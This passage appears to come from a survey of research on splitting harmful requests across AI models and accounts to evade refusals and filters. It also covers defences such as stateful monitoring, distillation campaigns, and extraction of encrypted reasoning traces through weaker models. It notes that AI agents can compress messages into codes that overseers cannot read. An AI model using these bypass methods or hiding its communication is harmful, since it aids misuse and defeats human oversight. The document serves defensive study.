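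The attacker's own model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored close to chance on the biology questions. When it split each question into parts, asked a strong model about them and reasoned from the replies, its score rose by nearly 50%. The table compares this method with asking the strong model directly and with the best of four jailbreaks. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a score can fall below the 25% expected from guessing.

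| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

Splitting had its largest advantage against GPT-5, which refused nearly every whole question but answered 48.3% of the parts. Jailbreaks did better than splitting against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less. The gains from splitting were smaller on cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them.

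The experiment used only 50 questions, so each counts for two percentage points, and it relied on agreement among models instead of expert review. When a strong model was willing to answer a whole question, splitting the question lowered accuracy, so combining the parts did not recover everything the model could do.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tried splitting on nine newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The goals were a phishing kit and a simple incendiary weapon, and an expert divided each into steps beforehand. On average, attacks succeeded in 18.7% of runs when the researchers submitted the steps in a single prompt, 26% when they submitted them one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when they used separate sessions with no shared history. An attack counted as successful if another model judged that it met at least half of a checklist.

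The effect of splitting varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. It made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, and Isak and Dressman don't claim that it always works. Attacks also failed differently in separate sessions, where a smaller share of the failures were refusals and more happened because one step went wrong and later steps lacked what they needed from it.

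The results for fraud are similar. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) compared tasks divided into innocent-sounding steps with openly malicious versions. Help given for the innocent-sounding versions was rated 0.86 points more usable on average, and Claude Sonnet 4's rating rose from 1.25 to 2.03. Because the versions differed in both wording and division, the comparison doesn't show how much the division contributed.

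In nearly all these experiments, the strong model had the knowledge but declined to use it, so they test refusals better than they test partitions. A model that never learned virology can't supply it however the attacker divides the question, so the attacker has to find another component that did learn it. The unlearned Llama model comes closest to this, but none of these researchers attacked a model trained without the subject, such as the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues. Those models could still use virology that someone put in the prompt, so an attacker may need only one permitted source of the missing facts.

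### Judging a user's requests together

A filter that sees one request at a time has trouble detecting a harmful question that has been split into parts. Brown and colleagues gave Llama Guard, a standard filter, pairs of requests, one from a split-up harmful question and one from a harmless question. It rated the request from the harmful question as more suspicious 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Training the filter on examples of this attack raised the figure to 76%.

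Their alternative, the "stateful" defence in the benchmark's name, stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests. A model reads them together and decides whether to block the user. The defence doesn't simply store the latest requests, because an attacker could then push the suspicious ones out by asking about recipes and holidays. When Llama 3 70B judged the stored requests together, the figure rose from 71% to 86%.

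False alarms are a serious problem for the defence. When Brown and colleagues set it to catch 90% of the harmful cases, only 13% to 19% of its alarms were correct, so a provider that used it as it stands would block at least four innocent users for every guilty one. The share of correct alarms stayed roughly the same even if just one request in 4,000 was harmful, whereas almost every alarm was false when the filter judged each request on its own.

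Isak and Dressman would instead keep a separate checklist of the attack components each user has obtained, such as a fake login page and a program that sends e-mail. Harmless requests don't change the checklist. When a user has enough of the components of a known attack, the system raises an alarm. This method only covers attacks whose components experts have listed, and it assumes that each attacker uses only one user ID.

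Both defences fail if the attacker spreads requests over accounts that the provider can't connect. Brown and colleagues reply that opening accounts takes effort and may look suspicious, and that Anthropic has disrupted a real spying campaign partly by banning the accounts involved. Providers could also check identities as banks do.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that without such checks, better filters alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a dangerous program. The accounts may belong to three strangers or to one person. If the provider's records are the same in both cases, any rule it follows will treat them alike, even though only one is an attack.

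The provider has some chance of telling attackers from honest customers who want the same pieces if the honest customers use long-standing accounts, because new accounts then stand out. If honest customers also use new accounts that look the same, the provider can stop more attackers only by blocking more honest customers. Even when new accounts stand out, detection fails if attackers can try again and learn from what the provider blocks.

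Sun and colleagues tested this with 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces. They allowed a defence to block at most 1% of the honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Each of the ten defences either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. They conclude that a provider needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable identities, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how customers use the answers.

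Using several providers has the same effect as using accounts that nobody can link, because each company sees only the requests sent to it. If one company sells an AI system for biology and another sells one for programming, neither can tell that the same person is using both unless they compare records. A developer that offers all its components through one interface can examine a single log, provided that each customer has only one account.

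### Facts left as hints in the training data

In these experiments the attacker combines the permitted parts, but a model might do this itself during training. A developer who filters the training data can remove every statement of a dangerous fact and still leave enough hints for the model to work it out.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could work out withheld facts from permitted documents, using harmless facts. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and hidden cities identified only by numbers. One example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. No document named the hidden city, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city the number stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time, averaged over five hidden cities, without writing out any reasoning.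 It could often pick out the local food as well.

The model essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the distances in the prompt, again without letting it write out its reasoning. This suggests that it had identified the city during training and was not just recalling distances and calculating when asked.

In another task, the model saw single coin tosses. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. In 22 of 24 cases, Treutlein and colleagues could use a fine-tuned model's probabilities to tell which coin it had seen. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both.

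A later paper, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), reports that models trained to choose the risky option in a series of decisions could sometimes describe themselves as risky without having been told so. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats this as the same ability that Treutlein and colleagues tested, inferring a common pattern from many observations in the training data. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the mechanism behind sound inferences also produces false ones, because a model can link ideas that merely appear together. A model that seems to have recovered a missing fact may therefore have invented it.

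These experiments do not show that a model can rebuild dangerous knowledge from what a filter leaves behind. Each hidden city came with about 5,000 clean measurements, and a few accurate distances are enough to locate a point on the globe. Hints about a real weapon would be scarcer and mixed with unrelated text, and they might not be enough to determine the answer. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to be able to piece together withheld knowledge in cases that matter for safety.

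The results from O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models support that judgement. The models scored no better than chance on the strictest biology test, despite any hints left in their training text. The comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 suggests that the ability grows with model size. If it does, a filter that worked on a small model may work less well on a much larger one.

### Private facts divided among agents

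A company might give each of its agents one table of records so that none can see a customer's whole file. One agent might hold the name for each customer number, another the record of what each customer bought, and a third might handle insurance claims. Someone who asks all three can learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought equipment for monitoring his heart, even though no agent has revealed anything private by itself.

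Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios with tables like these. Some combinations revealed a private fact, and others revealed a harmless fact that the questioner had good reason to want. The researchers gave the questioner, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, a correct plan of what to ask, so the results show what happens once an attacker knows what to ask.

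The study compared several ways for the agents to decide whether to answer. In the simplest, each agent reasoned about its own table. In another, each agent guessed what the questioner already knew and wanted to learn. In a third, the agents shared their records of questions and answers, and any agent could veto a reply. In each cell of the results table, the first figure is the share of private inferences the agents prevented, and the second is the share of harmless inferences that succeeded.

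| Model running the agents | Own table only | Guessing the questioner's aim | Shared record and veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% / 68.9% | 88.8% / 57.1% | 86.5% / 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% / 65.9% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 89.9% / 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% / 63.6% | 94.2% / 61.6% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

The figures for Qwen3 and Gemini in the simplest arrangement probably don't show partial protection, because harmless inferences failed about as often as private ones. This suggests that the questioner sometimes lost track and that the agents hardly distinguished between harmless and private inferences. GPT-5 did distinguish between them without special instructions.

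Patil and colleagues favour the shared record because it prevents most private inferences and interferes least with harmless ones. But the record contains the agents' answers, so every agent receives the pieces that the others have given out. This is a drawback for a company that divided its data on purpose, because an attacker who takes over one agent could read those pieces in the record.

The shared record may not be necessary. When a single Qwen3 agent voted several times on each question and refused if any vote was against answering, the average of the two percentages was 78.7%, compared with 78.4% with the shared record. GPT-5 reached 78.0% when the researchers told each agent which combinations were sensitive and let it see earlier questions, compared with 77.2% with the shared record. Even the best arrangement allowed the harmless inference and prevented the private one in only 61.8%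 of matched pairs.

### How much skill the combining takes

Some of these attacks work only if the model that joins the pieces is already fairly capable. With the same help from Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B produced a working program with the intended flaw in 42.7% of Jones and colleagues' tests, but Llama 2 13B did so in only 4%. Glukhov and colleagues found that many failures in their tests came from the small model's questions, which left out necessary context or just repeated the forbidden question. When Brown and colleagues trained the weak model on 700 harmless examples of splitting questions and allowed it more parts, its score with o3's help rose from 52.0% to 68.8%.

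A combiner can also be too capable to need much help. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, answered 73% of the biology questions both alone and with help from GPT-5, although help from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its score to 85%. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71% with help from GPT-5, but mainly because it refused many of the questions when asked directly. Splitting is therefore most useful to an attacker whose own model can combine the pieces but can't produce them. As open models improve, more attackers will be able to combine difficult pieces, but the models will also be able to answer the questions in today's tests without help.

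Other cases need hardly any skill. Two customers who forward each other's questions only have to know who can answer what. In Isak and Dressman's tests, the expert had done the difficult thinking before the first session, and anyone with the list of steps could have submitted them. John's purchases and his name share a customer number, so a spreadsheet could match them. Giving each table its own numbering would break that link, but it would also prevent the harmless combinations the company keeps the tables for.

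## Experiments: what divided information costs a group of AI systems

A company that divides its records among several agents still needs them to combine those records for ordinary work, much as an attacker combines pieces from several models. Dividing the records leads to wrong answers if the agents combine them badly, and if the agents combine them by sharing everything with each other, the records are hardly divided anymore.

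### Facts that matter only together

Psychologists have studied this problem in people since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the *hidden-profile* task. In this task, each member of a group knows some facts that the whole group shares and some that nobody else knows. The shared facts favour a wrong choice, and the group can identify the right one only by pooling the unshared facts.

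Suppose three agents must choose between two suppliers, North and South. All three know that North is cheaper and closer. Only the first agent knows that South has a better safety record, only the second knows that South delivers on time more often, and only the third knows that South's contract is easier to leave. If every fact counts equally, each agent sees two points for North and one for South, so all three vote for North. If they pooled their facts, they would see three points for South and two for North.

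Discussion may not bring out the facts that only one agent holds. If each of three agents mentions one of its three facts at random, a given shared fact has a 70% chance of coming up, because any of the agents may mention it, while a given private fact has a 33% chance. All three private facts come up in one round out of 27. Groups of people have the same difficulty. Across 65 studies summarised in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), they talked much more about shared facts than unique ones, and were far less likely to find the right answer than groups that had complete information.

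### Groups against one model with everything

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the task into HiddenBench, a test for language models. In one of its 65 problems, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also all know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. The right answer is North Hill, which still has a driveway, but no agent can tell this from its own facts.

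Across 15 models, groups reached 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single models with all the facts reached 80.7%. The best groups, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, 31 points below the same model's score with all the facts. Li and colleagues also gave three of the problems to people, who scored 38.5% after discussion and 60.4% with all the facts. On the same three problems, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% after discussion and 73.3% with all the facts.

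The size of the gap depends partly on which problems were chosen. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and seldom solved without them. HiddenBench therefore shows how badly groups can do when the facts are divided awkwardly, but it doesn't measure how badly they do in everyday work.

To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues made every agent state everything it knew in its first message. On 18 problems, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could evidently use the missing facts but had not been sharing them. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports a similar failure on a logic puzzle, where human groups almost always shared unique information early but language-model groups often never mentioned it. Sharing facts is not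 always enough, though. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) treats disclosing evidence and using it as separate bottlenecks.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a mathematical account of why a wrong majority survives discussion. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides this with probability *c*. Having stated the majority's answer, it adopts that answer as its own with probability *a*. Open disagreement makes agents reconsider, which moves them towards the right answer at a net rate γ. A small correct minority grows only if

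(1 − c)γ > ca, or equivalently c < γ ÷ (γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, a group stays wrong if its agents hide more than about 55% of their disagreements.

In tests with nine models, groups gained less from discussion the further they were above their own threshold. Models that reason before answering spoke up more often, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily, which lowered the threshold. These models tended to share the evidence that supported their answer and withhold the rest. Switching the reasoning off made discussion more useful.

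### Whether newer models do better

On HiddenBench, newer models still do much worse when they have to pool their facts through ordinary discussion. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 95.4% of the problems when it had all the facts, but groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents solved only 43.1% after taking turns to speak. That 52-point gap is about the same as the average gap Li and colleagues found in older models.

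Organising the discussion better closed this gap. Babu and colleagues added a controller that reads the discussion, estimates how uncertain and divided the agents are, and checks whether the last message contained anything new. The controller then gives one agent an instruction, such as to challenge the leading answer or to supply a fact nobody has mentioned. Requests for facts go to whichever agent has spoken least. With this help, DeepSeek-V4-Pro groups solved every problem. Li and colleagues had already raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 80% with a simpler routine, in which each agent gives one or two facts and a reason why the leading answer may be wrong.

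Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Groups of the small model Qwen3-8B solved 14.9% of HiddenBench in Babu and colleagues' comparison but 64.2% in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Such a large gap between two versions of the same test suggests that how researchers run the discussion matters as much as the model.

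*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging progress. The study gave two copies of a model half of a problem each and compared the pair with one copy that had the whole problem. Across 32 kinds of task and 11 models, the loss from dividing the problem shrank steadily as models became more capable. The weakest models lost about half of their success, and the best still lost some. The pairs knew from the start that each copy held only half of the information, which removes much of what makes HiddenBench difficult. Neither this study nor *Consilience* included the leading closed models of late 2026, so the loss for those is unknown.

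Pairs failed mostly because the agents communicated poorly. An agent would state something that neither half of the problem contained, fail to ask for information it lacked, or propose an answer without first combining the two halves. Its partner would then accept the answer without checking it. A prompt that warned against all four mistakes recovered a substantial part of the loss.

Agents with divided information may even lack a shared vocabulary for exchanging it. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents solve a maze with about half of the squares hidden on each agent's map. In one exchange, an agent gave positions as row and then column, and its partner read them as column and then row. The start (1,1) and goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the mismatch wasn't apparent at first. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse in pairs than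 alone.

### What the messages give away

Forcing every agent to state all its facts nearly closed the gap on HiddenBench. But every agent then held all the facts, which exposes even more than Patil and colleagues' shared record did.

Chen and colleagues' training method shows that the two aims conflict directly. They rewarded an agent for each message according to how much it raised the probability of the right answer for the agents that received it. If a fact raises that probability from a quarter to a half for two recipients, the agent that shared it receives a reward of one bit for each. Glukhov and colleagues, who wanted to limit what a model reveals, used almost the same quantity to measure leakage. Training raised Qwen3-8B's HiddenBench score from 64.2% to 75.0%, and the share of private facts the agents disclosed from 68.5% to 74.3%. Some of the gain probably came without loss of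 protection, because the training also taught agents to make better use of the messages they received.

In 50 scenarios from *AgentLeak* (2026), task success fell to between 35% and 65% when agents could not share any sensitive data. *PAC-BENCH* (2026) also found that privacy rules substantially impaired collaboration. In *MAGPIE* (2025), agents leaked much of the information they were told to protect and still struggled to finish their tasks.

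A developer might want components to share their conclusions but keep the underlying facts private. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) considers agents that exchange only the actions they propose, which reduces communication considerably. In the case of the two suppliers, however, the agents would exchange three proposals for North without any information that could correct them.

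Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, measured how such a restriction affects accuracy. In their example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally common, each agent can only estimate a 50% chance of a match. They can settle the question by exchanging the connector types, but not by exchanging these estimates. In a fuller version that also included capacities and temperatures, groups that shared only probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, and groups that shared the facts got all 60.

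Chu and Shen also limited the length of messages. One agent held a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and another knew which entry the group needed. With a limit of 64 tokens, the group got 74 of 100 cases right when the first agent sent as much of its table as would fit. When the second agent began by saying which entry it needed, the group got all 100 right.

Asking first also protects more, since the table's owner reveals one entry instead of dozens. This works only if the questions are few, because someone who asks about all 64 entries gets the whole table. The question itself may also be sensitive, for instance if it names a customer's illness.

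Limiting message length is a weak safeguard. Chu and Shen found that the agent could use a compact code to send the entire 64-entry table within the limit, since 64 yes-or-no answers take only 16 hexadecimal digits. Donald Hobson made a related point in a comment on Richard_Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020), a forum post about groups of advanced AI systems. A tight limit might make messages easier to supervise by limiting them to the most important information, but it also encourages the systems to compress their messages until they look like noise to anyone without the code.

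### Which tasks divide cleanly

Some tasks need very little exchange. Chu and Shen had three agents each read an unreliable sensor on the same machine, along with an inspection report that all three could see. Each agent shared only its estimate of the probability that the machine was faulty. A simple formula, which counts the inspection report once instead of three times, combined these estimates into exactly the answer that the full readings would have given. This works because each reading is separate evidence about the machine. It fails for the connectors, and for the river and the dam, because in each case the two pieces of information are informative only when compared.

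*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of links affects groups of 2 to 100 agents. It split the data for 30 computing tasks equally among the agents and compared each group with a single agent that had all the data. The table shows how much of the single agent's success the groups lost when all the agents used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Kind of task | Example | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents |
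|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent collects a short result from each of the others | Finding the largest number | 15% | 33% | 46% |
| Each agent depends mainly on its neighbours | Keeping a running total | 31% | 70% | 80% |
| Any agent may depend on any other | Sorting a list | 49% | 85% | 100% |

The test is stricter than most companies would need, because every agent had to give the complete answer. The ranking of tasks is still useful for deciding how to divide information. To find the largest number, each agent can share one figure and keep the rest of its data private, so the task that loses the least accuracy also exposes the least data. Sorting, by contrast, requires the agents to share nearly all their data.

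Larger groups also did more work, but each agent contacted a smaller share of the others. With DeepSeek-V3.1, groups of 100 produced about 90 times as many tokens per round as pairs did, yet each agent sent only about 14 messages, with 99 others to reach. Agents often answered too soon. In one run, an agent submitted its result after contacting 28 of the 100. Other groups never agreed on an answer, and some agents received all the data but miscalculated.

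The same pattern appears outside computing exercises. In *The Collaboration Tax*, all 11 models lost the most performance on spatial tasks such as finding a route, where one misunderstood step makes the later steps wrong. They lost less on questions about relationships, where an error usually affects only one answer. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) tested four models on 18 tasks. Success averaged 83% with direct access, 74% with indirect but centralised access, and 45% when access was spread among other agents.

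A developer who divides knowledge by subject can therefore expect to lose little on requests that stay within one subject or need only a short result from each. Designing a vaccine might require the biology and programming components to revise each other's work many times, so the developer would have to accept either worse results or a lot of communication between them.

### The economics of gathering knowledge in one place

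Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who often cannot put it into words. Before AI, this was a practical reason to leave much knowledge where it was. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI weakens this reason, because it turns local know-how into data and model weights that a company can copy cheaply and lets the centre process far more information than a human manager could.

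Their economic model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. No contract can specify how hard a manager should work at learning the neighbourhood's tastes, so the effort depends on what the manager stands to gain. Let *v* be the value of a little more effort when a manager works with headquarters and one café. If headquarters owns both cafés, coordinating them multiplies this value by λ, and bargaining gives the manager λv/6 of it. A manager who owns the café gets v/6, plus αv/2 for being able to walk away, where α is the fraction of *v* that the manager could produce alone. The remaining terms are the same for the manager in both cases, and headquarters always has stronger incentives when it owns the cafés. Central ownership is therefore certain to be better when

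λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager alone could produce a fifth of the value, coordination would have to raise the value of effort by more than 60% for central ownership to be better. But if headquarters cannot obtain the managers' knowledge, owning a second café adds nothing to what it can produce with one manager, and local ownership is better. AI makes the knowledge transferable, so the gain from coordination can again justify central ownership.

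A partition deliberately restores the barrier that Hayek thought unavoidable. The model concerns people who bargain over their pay, so its inequality does not apply directly to components with a single owner. Coordinating related decisions still brings a gain, though, and a developer who keeps components apart gives up part of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that some conditions still favour decentralisation, and warn that concentrated economic power can become concentrated political power. In the comments on his post, Ngo replied to a similar argument about economies of scale with another objection, that a group giving all its resources to one AI system may not know whether the system shares its aims.

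Specialists can also be easier to maintain, because a developer can retrain a tax component when the law changes and leave the others alone. They can be cheaper to run too, which is why Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to buy them. Suppose, with invented prices, that a specialist costs 1 cent per turn and a general model costs 5 cents per question. A question within one subject takes one turn, or 1 cent. A question that crosses three subjects takes four turns from each of three specialists, or 12 cents. The specialists are then cheaper overall if fewer than about 36% of questions cross subjects.

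That calculation leaves out wrong answers, and cheap models tend to be the worst at working together. Davidson and colleagues found especially large losses in small models distilled from larger ones, such as GPT-5-nano. They recovered much of the loss by having a stronger model write the first few messages before the weaker one took over. The stronger model saw only its own half of the map, so the improvement came from a clearer start to the conversation and did not require combining the two halves beforehand.

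## Observation: copying campaigns and restricted products

In the theoretical example, a copier could buy answers in any subject the developer sold, and dividing the subjects among components barely changed his bill. Those prices were imaginary, but since early 2026 AI companies and the US government have described what they say are real copying campaigns, including what the copiers asked for and how they got access.

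Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The table shows what each developer sought, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
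| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grades for other answers, and replies on political topics that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that use tools or operate a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

None of the three seems to have wanted all of Claude's abilities. MiniMax ran by far the largest campaign and concentrated on programming and tools, so a Claude that knew no biology or law would have served it just as well.

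Besides collecting answers from Claude, DeepSeek had it grade answers against a scoring guide. Such grades are useful for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, as a substitute for the hidden reasoning trace.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 per account, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed. Anthropic said a typical prompt from these campaigns looks harmless by itself, and the pattern becomes clear only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It linked the accounts through shared payment methods, internet addresses and synchronised timing. A defence that judges a user's requests together needs this kind of evidence.

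The copiers got many of their accounts from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. If a developer gave each account only one speciality, a network of this size could collect every speciality by opening accounts of each kind.

Copiers can also quickly switch to copying a different model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

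### Several teachers for one student

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a cybersecurity advisory about Chinese companies that copy American models on a large scale. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. They said that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

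For DeepSeek, the agencies list twelve teacher models from four American companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Moonshot's list has eighteen entries from the same four. The copying again focused on selected skills. DeepSeek's included legal specialisation and several kinds of writing, Moonshot's included software engineering and mathematics, and Alibaba's included customer service dialogue and the creation of images and characters. According to the agencies, the companies doing the copying tried to take the best features of each American model.

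The most advanced American AI is therefore divided among competitors, each with its own weights, staff and security. A thief would have to break into all four companies to steal all their weights, but a copier needed only accounts, and could train one student model on whichever company's model was best at each skill. The division did not stop the copying, and made it harder to notice. The agencies say the copiers deliberately spread their requests to avoid detection, and recommend that providers share what they detect.

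Some of the access came through aggregators, which sell many companies' models and automatically obscure who is asking. Aggregators would also weaken the small protection that separate endpoints offered in the theoretical example, because an aggregator connects to each endpoint once for all its customers and saves each of them most of that work.

The agencies say DeepSeek drew on its twelve teachers between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5, one of the twelve, until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5, another, until late September. Perhaps the dates are wrong, or the list includes teachers for later versions of DeepSeek's models. It is also unclear why Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports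 that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September, arguing that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique.

Google and OpenAI have reported campaigns too. Google counted more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model in one campaign and blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive advantage, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI said that a campaign that began in early July 2026 had a narrower target, its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI linked parts of that campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

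### Why copiers want the reasoning

The answer to a programming problem might be three corrected lines of code. The reasoning trace shows which explanations the model considered, which it ruled out and how it found the fault. Training a student model on the trace teaches it how to look for the fault, in addition to what the correction looks like, which it could learn from the answer alone.

Anthropic trained some student models on full traces of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning and others on summaries, then compared them. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real faults in open-source software. Students trained on full traces scored 80.4%, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

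The summaries protected less when the student started out weaker. When it could already solve 70% of the problems, full traces added 10.4 points and summaries only 1.8, so summarising removed most of the benefit. When it started at 60%, full traces added 20.4 points and summaries 11.8, so a copier with only the summaries still got more than half of the benefit.

OpenAI reached a similar result with student models trained on programming and defensive security work. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that exact traces produced better students than high-level summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning.

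An independent comparison of nine defences in March 2026 found more mixed results. The researchers used Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the teacher and the still smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the student. Rewording the teacher's answers barely harmed the student's performance. Planting bad data in them mainly made its conversation less fluent. Removing the written reasoning cut its mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not affect its programming.

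The programming result and Anthropic's come from different tests, which may explain why they seem to conflict. The nine-defence comparison used HumanEval+, which requires short, self-contained functions that a model can often write without much working. SWE-bench problems require a model to search through a large body of existing code, so a record of the search is presumably more useful to a copier. The nine-defence comparison also assumed an unsophisticated copier, and its teacher and student came from the same family of models, which may have made copying easier.

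Altering answers may work better if the provider alters the reasoning directly. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that just instructing a model to rewrite a teacher model's reasoning traces made them much less useful for training a student model, while the teacher's performance stayed the same or improved. The rewriting could also plant a *watermark*, a hidden pattern that the student picks up and that later identifies it as a copy. The three US agencies also advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect copying, but warn that the copiers run quality checks to detect such changes.

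A copier can also keep training the student model after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the usual practice of testing a student immediately after distillation. Some defences that looked effective at that point failed after reinforcement learning. Simple attacks using data that companies' interfaces readily provide improved a student's reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden traces. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

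OpenAI's student models still benefited from exact traces after reinforcement learning, but that training was light, and longer training might have removed the advantage. Because reinforcement learning takes computing power, hiding the traces may raise a copier's costs without preventing the copier from acquiring the skill.

### Reasoning exposed through a weaker model

Companies that hide a model's reasoning still have to keep it somewhere during a conversation, because the model may need it for the next reply. To avoid storing it themselves, several companies encrypt the reasoning and send it to the customer, who can't read it. The customer's software then returns it with each new request.

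Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found a weakness in this arrangement at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Many of each company's models could read traces written by its other models. The strongest models had extensive training in refusing to reveal their reasoning, but the weaker, cheaper models had less. The researchers passed encrypted traces from strong models to weaker ones and got the weaker ones to write them out in plain text, without having to break the encryption or persuade the strong models to reveal their reasoning.

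The researchers couldn't compare the recovered text with the originals, which only the companies have. Instead, they checked its length against the number of reasoning tokens the companies reported. The two usually matched closely across 120 programming problems.

The same weakness exposed customers' data. Developers often publish logs of their work with AI agents without knowing what the encrypted traces in them contain. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning from public sites and found 182 passwords, keys and other credentials, along with 367 items of personal information. Some of the personal information had never appeared in the user's input. When the model refused a request, the traces could also contain hazardous material that it had left out of its visible answer.

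All three companies blocked the demonstrated attacks after the researchers reported them, according to Enterprise DNA, a training and consulting firm. Anthropic now prevents its older models from reading newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI ties each reasoning trace to the conversation that produced it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed.

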